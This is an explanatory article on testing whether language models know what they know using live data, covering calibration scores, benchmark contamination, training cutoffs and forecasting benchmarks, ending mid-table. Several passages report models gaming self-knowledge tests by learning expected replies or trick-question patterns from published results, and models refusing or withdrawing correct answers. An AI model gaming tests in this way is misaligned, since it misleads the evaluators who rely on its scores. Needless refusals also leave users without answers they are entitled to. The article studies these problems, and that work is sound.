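# Using live data to test whether language models know what they know

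## What the test measures and why the date of the answer matters

Metacognition is a system's ability to monitor its own knowledge and performance, and to use that information to decide whether to answer, hedge, abstain or look something up. The idea comes from the psychology of memory. Josef Hart showed in 1965 that people who cannot recall a name can still judge fairly reliably whether they will remember it, and the child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers now study the same ability in large language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

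Research on metacognition in language models is young, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of the term. Some papers use it for little more than a model revising its own draft. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is stricter. It divides metacognition into knowledge of one's own abilities and limits, monitoring of how a task is going, and control, which means using that information to change course. When Google DeepMind opened a public contest for new tests in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, listed metacognition among the five abilities with the largest gap in evaluation.

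A test about quantities that keep changing, such as stock prices and temperatures, might fill the gap. No model can have read today's price during its training, so it cannot answer correctly by reciting what it read. It is less clear than it seems how much this helps the tester.

A language model asked for the capital of Australia should simply answer Canberra. If asked when some minor nineteenth-century treaty took effect, it might give a year and a confidence, say 60%. It should abstain if asked the name of a stranger's dog. If asked for the current temperature in Oslo, a model with access to a weather service should look it up. Each response requires a judgement about what the model knows or can find out (monitoring) and a choice that fits that judgement (control). Monitoring does not always lead to the right control. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal state carried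 information about likely failure, but its behaviour did not change.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that one knows it

Psychologists can measure memory and self-knowledge separately. In a 2008 memory experiment by Balcomb and Gerken, three-year-olds could decline a trial. The experimenters later had them choose an answer anyway, and the children did better on the trials they had accepted than on the ones they had declined. Accuracy over all the trials measures memory, and the difference in accuracy between accepted and declined trials measures self-knowledge. A child with a poor memory could still do well on the second measure.

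Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-5, using dated facts about the American economy. On facts filtered to remove those that were easy to guess, GPT-5 picked the right value 76% of the time, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Yet it claimed to know the value only 38% of the time, and when it said it didn't know, it still picked the right value 61% of the time. Judged by its answers, GPT-5 knew many of the values it said it didn't know.

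The opposite failure, answering without knowing the answer, is probably more familiar. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about events in the news and instructed them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B became much less accurate for events after September 2023, yet it declined only 32% of the questions about them, and its responses averaged 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2. xAI's Grok-4 declined 77% of the questions about events after the date when its own accuracy dropped. This may reflect better self-knowledge, but Pęzik and colleagues point out that developers also train some models to decline questions about anything after a declared date. A model that follows such a rule can decline the right questions without checking what it remembers.

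### Training data and the stated cutoff

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting a very large body of material, called the training data. Anthropic describes the training data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models. If a fact appears often enough in the training data, the weights change in a way that lets the model produce the fact later without being given a document that contains it.

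Test questions are also on the internet, so a model's training data may contain the questions, their answers or close variants. This is called contamination. Burnell and colleagues want private, held-out tests because a good score on items a system was trained on is weak evidence of its general ability. Contamination can distort a test of self-knowledge in two ways. Suppose a published table of results shows that most models get question 17 wrong. A model trained on that table could learn the answer or learn to sound unsure about the question, and either would raise its score.

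Developers publish a stated cutoff, the date they give for the end of a model's training data, but the model's knowledge can be less reliable for the months just before it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a reference page for programmers, therefore lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both fall in June 2026 for Fable 5.1. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training data runs to July 2025.

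OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. But according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), web crawling continued until about May, and the latest collection of any training data was on 6 August, four weeks before the model's European release on 3 September. A tester who trusted the April date and asked about a July share price could not rule out that the model had learned the answer in training. For this reason, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a stated cutoff as a guideline and the release date as the firm upper limit.

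### Three dates and four kinds of question

Whether a model could have memorised an answer depends on three dates: when its training data ends, when the question is asked, and when the answer becomes fixed. For example, a model's training data might end on 6 August 2026, and a user might ask it four questions on Wednesday 2 December 2026.

| Kind of question | Example | When the answer becomes fixed | Could it be in the weights? | Could it be online? |
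|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fact | What was US inflation in June 2023? | Before training ends | Yes | Yes |
| Recent fact | What did this share close at on 2 November 2026? | After training, before asking | No | Yes |
| Present value | What is the price now? | At the moment of asking | No | Yes, in a live feed, perhaps with a delay |
| Future value | Will it close higher on Friday? | After asking | No | No; only forecasts and clues |

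A live question is about a changing quantity whose correct answer is only settled after training. Every row of the table except the fixed fact fits this definition, but the rows call for different behaviour. For a recent fact or a present value, other people already know the answer and a search would find it. A model with good metacognition recognises that it lacks the answer and searches, or abstains if it has no search tool. If the question is about a future value, such as Friday's closing price when it is only Wednesday, nobody knows the answer yet, so the model should give a probability. A model that refuses to answer until it has looked up Friday's price misunderstands its position as badly as one that states the price with certainty.

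In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) formally define the case where the answer lies in the future. The forecaster gives a probability at time *t*, using only what was available before *t*. The event resolves at a later time τ, when the true answer becomes known and the tester can score the forecast. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways later information can spoil the test. It can enter through the model's weights, if the training data included the outcome, or through its inputs, if a document or data feed contains information from after *t*. Live questions prevent leaks through the weights, but only questions about the future also prevent leaks through the inputs, because there is no outcome to leak before τ. Paleka and colleagues therefore consider it the gold standard to ask a model unresolved questions, wait for the outcomes, and score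 its predictions. The drawback is the wait, which can last months for political events but only two days for Friday's close.

A language model has no clock, so it gets the date from the text it receives, often from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested the effect of changing that date. In every combination of model and test, some answers changed when one plausible date replaced another. Only Meta's Llama 3 models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, and only under dates outside 2024–2026. Under such dates, the small Llama-3.2-3B often refused to answer and objected to the date itself. Refusals made up 61% of its answers that went from right to wrong on two standard tests. A tester who counted those refusals as honest abstentions would have mistaken the model's confusion about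 the year for self-knowledge.

### Turning confidence into a score

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence each, about eighty should be correct. The crudest check is overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A model that averages 90% confidence and gets 60% of its answers right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A negative figure means the model is underconfident.

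Averages can cancel, however. Suppose a model gives fifty answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 35 are right, and fifty more at 0.6, of which 40 are right. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.75, so overconfidence is zero, though the model was wrong about itself in both groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after the tester has grouped the answers by confidence:

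$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $a_b$ is the group's accuracy and $c_b$ is its mean confidence. Mean confidence is 0.2 too high in the first group and 0.2 too low in the second, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.2.

A low ECE is limited evidence that a model knows what it knows. A second model with the same 75% accuracy could give every answer a confidence of 0.75. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't indicate which quarter of its answers were wrong. Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration from sensitivity, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The three-year-olds showed sensitivity, which is closer to what most people mean by knowing what one knows.

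The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The score penalizes confident errors heavily, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. If the event really has a probability of 0.8, a forecaster who states 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Stating 1 has an expected score of 0.20, and stating 0.5 always scores 0.25.

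More generally, if the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second depends only on the question, so neither skill nor self-knowledge can reduce it. If a share is as likely to rise as to fall by Friday, $q$ is 0.5 and the best expected score is 0.25. Almost anyone can score close to zero when asked whether it will snow in Singapore tomorrow. A Brier score therefore reflects both how well a model judged its position and how predictable the questions were. For a number such as tomorrow's temperature, the tester can ask for a range instead of a probability, but then needs a different score.

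### The claim to test

A model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist during its training. This gives live data an advantage over a fixed test, where a high score may always come from recall. The only doubt is whether the tester has the right date for the end of training.

The score does not necessarily measure self-knowledge. If a model answers every question of the form "will it close higher on Friday?" with a probability of 0.5, and half the shares rise, its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.25, which is also the best expected score if the prices are truly unpredictable. The model could do this without monitoring its own knowledge, because it could have learned from finance textbooks written years before that Friday that short-term price moves resemble coin flips. A model could also learn to say it lacks real-time data whenever a question contains the word "now". A model's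 confidence is evidence of self-knowledge only if it differs between the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong, in a way that a habit tied to the wording could not produce.

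## How fixed tests of self-knowledge get memorised

A fixed test keeps the same questions and answers after publication, so developers may unintentionally train later models on it. From that training data, a model can learn the answer to a question, roughly how hard the question is, and the reply that testers expect to questions of that type. Only learning the answer raises accuracy, but all three can improve the model's self-knowledge score.

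### Answers, difficulty and expected replies

A leaked answer usually raises a model's confidence as well. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and *LogitTrace* (2025) counts a continuation as memorised if its probability is high and clearly above those of the alternatives. Some testers use these same probabilities to measure confidence, and by that measure a model is almost by definition confident in an answer it has memorised.

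Suppose a model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly, with a mean confidence of 80%. Half the questions then leak into the next version's training data. The new version answers the leaked questions with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence, and is otherwise unchanged.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, all questions | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| New version, leaked half | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
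| New version, other half | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| New version, all questions | 77.5% | 87.5% | 10 points |

Overconfidence has halved, though the new version monitors itself no better than the old one. If every answer to an unleaked question has a confidence of exactly 80%, the ECE also falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.16. Sensitivity appears to rise too. If we take one right and one wrong answer at random and guess that the more confident one is right, we succeed 50% of the time with the old version, because the two are always tied. With the new version we succeed 75% of the time, counting ties as coin flips.

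The new version does know the leaked answers and is right to be sure of them, but a tester wants to know how far to trust it on other questions. On new questions, it is overconfident by 20 points, not 10.

Contamination can also make a model look worse. If the new version were 95% confident on the leaked half but only 70% accurate, its overall overconfidence would rise to 22.5 points. This could happen if the model found the questions familiar but had never properly learned the answers. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that models did worse on multiple-choice questions they had memorised than on ones they had not.

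Knowing how hard a question is changes confidence but not accuracy. Suppose published results show that most models get 60 of a test's 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong. A model that answers 90% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones correctly has an accuracy of 60%, as in the example above. If it has learned from the published results to state 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.15 on the hard ones, its ECE is zero. It has learned how other models did, and has not checked its own answers. (Wording can also hint at difficulty, which is a problem for live questions too.)

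The expected reply matters most when a test asks the model to act on its uncertainty. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models a fixed test of 524 questions and asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The score is the percentage of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the percentage of right answers it withdraws, so a model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer scores zero. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers and scored close to zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, depending on the task, although nearly all of them were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, at 39 points.

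However, a model can score well by withdrawing its answers to one type of question. Imagine a test with 80 ordinary questions, of which a model gets 72 right, and 20 trick questions, of which it gets 2 right. If the model withdraws its answer to every trick question, it withdraws 18 of its 26 wrong answers (69.2%) and 2 of its 74 right ones (2.7%). It scores 66.5 points just by recognising trick questions. Cacioli has published all the questions and results, including six trick questions about invented words that 17 of the 20 models got wrong without withdrawing any of their answers. A later model could learn from this to withdraw its answers to those six.

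### How much test material is online

In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of internet text and used it to look for questions from 24 tests. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of its strings appeared in the text. They sampled 1,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Of these, 27.7% were contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus of about 17 terabytes, and 13.5% in a web crawl from January 2025.

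Other tests ranged from much more contaminated to apparently clean. In DCLM-baseline the figure was 40.1% for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, and zero for WinoGrande, a test of common sense. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.2% in DCLM-baseline, 5.5% in the January 2025 crawl and 0.8% in the next crawl, so the level of contamination depends a good deal on which text a developer uses.

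Across all the tests, 82.6% of the contaminated questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the test's own format, and another 10.9% appeared without the answer. Those without answers may be a bigger problem for a self-knowledge test, because a model could learn to recognise a question without learning how to answer it.

Test questions get into web text in several ways. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the test's makers had taken some questions from websites, online quizzes had copied some from the test, and papers and blogs had quoted some as examples.

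An exact search misses questions that someone has reworded. It also can't show that a particular model trained on the text. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried two other methods on 513 MMLU questions, with very different results. A web search turned up 13.8% of the questions together with their answers. But when they hid a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked six models to fill it in, they counted 72.5% of the questions as memorised on average. I would put little weight on the larger figure

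, because models train by predicting text and can often guess a hidden word from its context.

### What exposure does to a score

A tester who finds a question in the training data still doesn't know how much it raised the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect directly, using new programming tasks whose answers no model could work out. Each task had a made-up code and four possible values, and a private list determined which value was right. Singh trained two versions of the same model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and tested both on every task. On each task, the difference in accuracy between the two versions shows the effect of having seen the answer.

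Without exposure, the models were correct about 25% of the time, as expected by chance. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model (Mistral 7B or Gemma 4 31B) and the programming language. This is a modest gain for 64 training examples per task. The estimate is for one controlled amount of training, and Singh does not present it as the average effect of contamination from the web.

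In the worked example above, the leaked half gained 35 points of accuracy. If it gained only as much as Singh's largest effect, and confidence did not change, overall overconfidence would fall from 20 points to 14.7 instead of 10. But Singh measured only accuracy, so the effect of the same exposure on confidence is still unknown.

The gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names of the data fields changed as well. But in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that rewording removed the gains. They trained small models from scratch on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, but about a hundred raised them sharply. When the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers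 in the problems, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones.

The two results may be compatible. Singh's paraphrased tasks kept the made-up code, so a model only had to link the code to a value. The models in the MATH experiment had to reproduce a whole worked solution, and the largest had 344 million weights, while Singh's smaller model had 7 billion. When a question is reworded, a model can probably still recall a memorised short factual answer more easily than a long derivation, which is a problem for tests of self-knowledge that rely on short factual questions.

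Contamination may not matter much for ranking models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on the original and reworded versions of four tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises all models' scores by roughly the same amount.

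If every model gains ten points of accuracy from memorising a test, their ranking stays the same. But calibration compares a model's accuracy with its own confidence, so the estimate of each model's overconfidence could still be wrong by up to ten points.

### Remembering the right confidence

Training data sometimes contain everything a model needs to work out the right confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, covering trivia, science, logic, reading, detection of false answers, and life expectancy. Across all six, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

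Michael and colleagues wrote the life expectancy questions themselves and called the set LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. The models averaged 34% confidence that their guesses were within one year, compared with a true probability of about 10%, and 81% confidence that they were within twenty years, compared with a true probability of 92%.

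The life tables are public, and so are past share prices. A model that has memorised them can calculate both the best guess and how confident to be in it. Michael and colleagues therefore used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to check the reasoning in all 8,261 responses for signs of recalled figures. It found strong evidence of recall in 22.3% of them, weak evidence in 26.9% and none in the rest.

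Strong evidence of recall appeared in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3, but in none from GPT-4o. The first three models also had the lowest calibration errors on LifeEval, between 0.025 and 0.031. Remembering the tables may not be why they were well calibrated, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a calibration error of 0.040 with strong evidence of recall in only one of its 751 responses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 0.098 with strong evidence in 35%. The three best-calibrated models and Claude Sonnet 3.7 are all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that may explain their calibration better than recall does.

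Some overconfidence remained in responses with no sign of recall, mostly from the chat models, which answer without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 3, for example, averaged 80% confidence in these responses, against a true probability of 53%. Recall of the tables therefore can't be the source of the chat models' overconfidence.

The check is less informative for the reasoning models. They averaged 47.2% confidence and 46.5% accuracy in the responses without signs of recall, but DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had only 35 to 45 such responses each. A model can also use a remembered figure without mentioning it, which a judge reading the written reasoning would miss.

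### Does memorisation inflate self-assessment?

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue that models overrate their abilities because they mistake memory for understanding. They asked each of four models to write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that were difficult but feasible for that model. In a separate prompt, each model confirmed that its tasks were feasible. Kale and Nadadur then made three altered versions of each task by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists.

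The models often reversed their judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 46% of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each. Kale and Nadadur reason that a model that understood the original task would also judge it feasible in a version that needs the same steps. They take the reversals as a strong sign that the models' confidence came from memorised problems and solutions.

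The reversals show that these self-assessments were unstable, but causes other than memorisation could explain them. The alterations may have made some tasks harder, or impossible. If a task lists the ingredients of a mixture as 40%, 35% and 25%, and each number changes separately, the total may no longer be 100%. Kale and Nadadur checked only 10% of the samples by hand. Rewording alone can also make a question harder. Xiao and Cheng found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on a reworded version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, than on the original.

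The prompts also differed. The model only had to reply with one word to confirm an original task, but if it called an altered task feasible, it also had to solve it. A model might reasonably be more cautious about calling a task feasible when it then has to solve it.

Finally, the tasks were borderline by design, since the prompt asked for ones "just the right side of your feasibility boundary". If a model calls such a task feasible 60% of the time, it would call 40% of the tasks that pass the confirmation step infeasible if asked again. Kale and Nadadur don't report repeating the question with unaltered tasks, so it is unknown how many of the reversals the alterations caused. They also scored only the models' judgements of feasibility, not their solutions. If a model could have solved an altered task that it turned down, its mistake was excessive caution about the new version rather than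 overconfidence about the original.

A better experiment would give the model the original tasks again with the same prompt, change one thing at a time, and check that each changed task can be solved. To link the inconsistency to memorisation, it would also need to show that models reverse themselves more often on tasks that resemble their training data. Until someone does this, "Mirage of Mastery" is good evidence that models are inconsistent but tells us little about why.

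### Protecting a test without changing its answers

The simplest protection is to keep the questions private. WinoGrande's makers withheld the answers to its test set, and according to *WinoWhat* (2025), an earlier search found only 1.1% of its separate validation set online. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors, and the questions are hard to keep private. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of proprietary models often can't share their weights, so testers have to send the questions to the developer's servers, which risks exposing them.

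Keeping a question secret may not protect it if other questions from the same test are public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on items with the same content as test questions but different wording. Scores also rose on held-back questions from the same test, but not on related tests, so the models had apparently become better at that particular test. On a test of self-knowledge, this could include learning when the right response to its questions is "I don't know".

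Another option is to alter the questions before each use. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compared ways of doing this and found that small changes stay faithful to the original test but do little against contamination, while large changes resist contamination better but no longer measure quite the same thing. The effect on scores can also be hard to interpret. When Reddy and Karmakar paraphrased 100 MMLU questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but GPT-4o's rose by 9 points, possibly because GPT-4o had written the paraphrases.

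Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more radical solution: publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A model turns a question's text into a large set of intermediate numbers and writes its answer from those. The test's makers would publish these numbers and keep the text private. A model could still answer from the numbers, but a developer would have no text to train on.

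This is still a proposal, and it has some difficult problems. Researchers have already recovered the original text from such numbers for some model designs. The numbers are also specific to one model, so a tester would have to translate them for every other. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of translation reduces accuracy only slightly, but a test of self-knowledge also needs the translation to preserve the model's confidence, and a small error might shift that confidence without changing the answer.

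All three remedies mainly protect the answers and do much less to hide what kind of test it is. If a developer knows that a test rewards models for withdrawing answers to trick questions, it can write its own trick questions and train a model to withdraw its answers to them. The model will then do the same on the real test, even if the real questions are private, reworded or encoded.

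## Choosing a changing quantity: stock prices, weather and alternatives

A changing quantity makes a good test only if someone publishes its value. The number of people in a town square at noon, for example, changes every day, but nobody publishes it.

A usable quantity has a public record that everyone accepts, so testers and developers don't argue over the answer. It changes often enough to supply new questions every day or week. The tester can write down in advance exactly how to read the answer from the record, and the publisher rarely revises it. The quantity also needs a simple forecast as a baseline, because an error of two degrees means little until we know how far off that forecast would have been. Finally, it needs many separate series that don't all rise and fall together.

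Series that move together are a bigger problem than they look. Suppose a tester asks about 110 shares on one day, and a model predicts that every one will rise. If the outcomes for any two shares have a correlation ρ of 0.2, the number of unrelated questions that would measure the model's accuracy equally well is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{110}{1+109\times 0.2} \approx 4.8.$$

The tester has asked 110 questions but learned only about as much as five would have shown. Asking about the same shares on many different days helps more than asking about more shares.

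### Two simple forecasts

Share prices meet most of these criteria. Exchanges publish thousands of them every trading day, and a closing price rarely changes after publication. But whether a price will rise or fall over a few days is close to random. If traders could tell on Wednesday that a share would be worth more on Friday, they would buy it immediately and push the price up.

For the same reason, the last price is a strong forecast of the next one. The forecast that a quantity will keep its last known value is called the persistence baseline. If a share closes at $50.00 on Wednesday and $50.60 on Friday, this baseline misses by $0.60. A model that predicted $51.50 for Friday got the direction right but missed by $0.90, so it would have done better to repeat Wednesday's price.

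Financial data are partly predictable. The US Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) compares several families of forecasting methods with a historical average. When results were pooled across all the datasets, every family beat the historical average. Deep learning and hybrid methods did best, though the differences between families were fairly small. The data cover bonds, options and bank reports as well as shares, so this is not evidence that anyone can predict next Friday's share price.

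Temperature is much easier to predict, because it depends on the season and the place. DBnomics' *Average temperature by day and by station for France* has daily figures for 62 stations. At Abbeville, in northern France, the mean since 2012 is 11.4°C, with a standard deviation of 5.7°C. That mean is a poor forecast for most days, because it is too low for July and too high for January.

The seasonal average, which is the mean for the same time of year in earlier years, is a better baseline. Suppose mid-January days at Abbeville average 4.5°C, and this 17 January turns out to be 6.0°C. The seasonal average misses by 1.5 degrees and the all-year mean by 5.4. The persistence baseline, which assumes the temperature will stay the same, would miss by 12 degrees if someone used it in July, when the temperature was 18°C.

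For temperature too, predicting no change often works well one day ahead. Several weeks ahead, the seasonal average is usually more accurate, and a tester can check past data to see which method is better for each time span. Weather services' forecasts are more accurate than both for several days ahead, so a model that can read them should be more certain about tomorrow's temperature than one that can't.

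Temperature also suits a test of self-knowledge because a model can answer some temperature questions better than others. Singapore's daily average barely changes all year, so a model without any weather data could safely give a narrow range for it, but it should give a wide one for Chicago in March. By contrast, if every share has about a 50% chance of rising, a model has no reason to be more confident about one share than another. Questions about the level of a price, rather than its direction, do vary somewhat in difficulty, because some shares move much more than others.

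Readings from neighbouring weather stations tend to rise and fall together, as do share prices in the same market, so sixty stations spread across several continents make a better test than sixty in France.

### ForecastBench: questions from templates

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a large forecasting test that uses both prices and temperatures. Each night a program updates its bank of questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events such as elections or estimate their chances. The other five are datasets: Yahoo Finance for share prices, DBnomics for French temperatures, FRED for economic statistics, ACLED for armed conflict and protests, and Wikipedia for facts such as chess ratings.

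When the test began, the bank held 6,435 questions, including 3,220 on conflict, 509 on shares and only 52 from DBnomics. Every two weeks, Karger and colleagues release 1,000 questions, drawn equally from each source so that the conflict questions don't outnumber the rest. Half of the set consists of pairs of questions, for which the model must give the probability of each combination of outcomes. A model that treats the temperatures at two French stations as unrelated will get these probabilities wrong.

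The program writes the dataset questions from templates with fixed wording, changing only the name, place or date. For temperature, the model gives the probability that the daily average at a station "will be higher on resolution_date than on forecast_due_date". For shares, it does the same for a company's closing price. For protests in Niger, the question is whether the number will "increase by at least 10% over this month's value". The model answers each dataset question for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead.

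The same wording can make a hard question or a trivial one, depending on the date. One question about Abbeville had a last recorded temperature of 17.95°C, with forecasts due on 21 July 2024. It was hard to predict whether 28 July would be warmer than 21 July, but easy to predict whether 17 January 2025 would be, because a January day that warm would be extremely unusual. If mid-January days average 4.5°C with a standard deviation of 4°C, a day at 17.95°C would be more than three standard deviations above average.

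The persistence baseline is no help with up-or-down questions, since a forecast of no change favours neither answer. The natural baseline is the base rate, which is how often questions of that type have come out "yes" in the past. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this on ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, using the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. (The public leaderboard, Epoch AI explains, adjusts this index for difficulty.)

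On the dataset questions, the base rates alone, without a language model, scored 58.3, while Murphy's AI forecaster, which searches the web and uses data tools, scored 62.7. These convert to Brier scores of about 0.174 and 0.139, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The base rates therefore achieved about two thirds of the AI forecaster's improvement over always answering 50%.

Recent readings may matter less for these questions than expected. Karger and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same reasoning instructions with and without the last recorded value, and it scored 0.138 on the dataset questions both times. It may have relied mostly on general expectations about each type of question. Good Judgment warns in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that developers can now prepare for those types because the dataset questions and their sources are public.

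### PriceSeer: a test built on prices alone

*PriceSeer* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 249 days of trading data for each of 110 US stocks from 11 sectors. The models had to predict the closing price 3, 5 and 10 trading days later. In some runs they also received financial indicators, news stories, or news stories that DeepSeek-V3.2 had falsified.

| Trading days ahead | Direction correct | Average error of the six models | Expected error of repeating the last price (illustrative) |
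|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 53% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 51% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

Liang and colleagues see potential in these results, but they don't report a persistence baseline, which is the error from always predicting the last known price. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of it. If a share's daily moves are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the average miss after *h* days is about 0.8 × 1.5% × √*h*. The real figure for these shares could be higher or lower. Still, the models' errors are about what we would expect from repeating the last price.

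The 60% is also weaker evidence than it looks because all the forecasts start from the end of the same price history, in early November 2025. If 60% of the shares happened to rise over the next three days, a model that always predicted a rise would have been right 60% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the direction correctly 70% of the time at three days and 46% at ten, but differences this large are unsurprising when the shares move together.

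Claude Sonnet 4.5's three-day forecasts had an average error of 0.62% for makers of everyday consumer goods and 4.13% for healthcare companies, so a model that could judge its own accuracy would give much wider ranges for healthcare. Giving the six models real news reduced their average error at three days from 2.35% to 2.15%, but increased it at ten days from 4.82% to 5.56%. Liang and colleagues asked the models for prices and for plans to invest 10,000 dollars, but not for their confidence, so the results don't show whether the news also made the models more confident in the ten-day forecasts it had made worse.

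### Tests that use new text or events

Some tests stay current by replacing their questions instead of tracking a changing quantity. LiveBench covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and other general abilities, with questions drawn partly from recent competitions, papers and news. It was designed to replace some of its questions each month and the whole set about every six months. If it replaces a sixth each month and a model's training ended three months ago, about half of the current questions predate the end of training and could have leaked into the training data.

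OKBench uses AI agents to write multiple-choice questions from the day's news. Uncheatable Eval measures how much probability a model assigns to the text of newly published papers, code and articles. Because it has no questions, a model cannot abstain or state its confidence.

Daily Oracle also takes its questions from the news, but words them as forecasts. The problem is that whoever writes each question already knows the outcome. News stories mostly report things that happened, and Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions right. One question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.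 A tester who uses prices or temperatures avoids the problem by fixing the list of shares, stations and dates in advance.

Questions about prices and temperatures are repetitive. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* criticises earlier automated tests for relying on such recurring sources. It describes a system in which AI agents researched the web to write 1,499 varied questions and, months later, to resolve them. But an agent needs judgement to decide from web pages whether an event has happened, so it can make mistakes that a program copying a temperature from a table can't.

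Scheduled official announcements are a compromise, because they are varied and easy to check, but many come only once a month or once a year. In August 2026 the live forecasting test FutureX, whose questions appear in *Futurex Online*, included a question about how many diabetes-treatment items England's health service would report for 2025/26. Another was about which category the US weather agency NOAA would assign to New Mexico in its temperature outlook for September. The answer to the second question was available before September began, because it depended on what NOAA published rather than on how warm the month turned out to be.

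| Test | Source of questions | Does the answer exist when the model is asked? | Designed to test |
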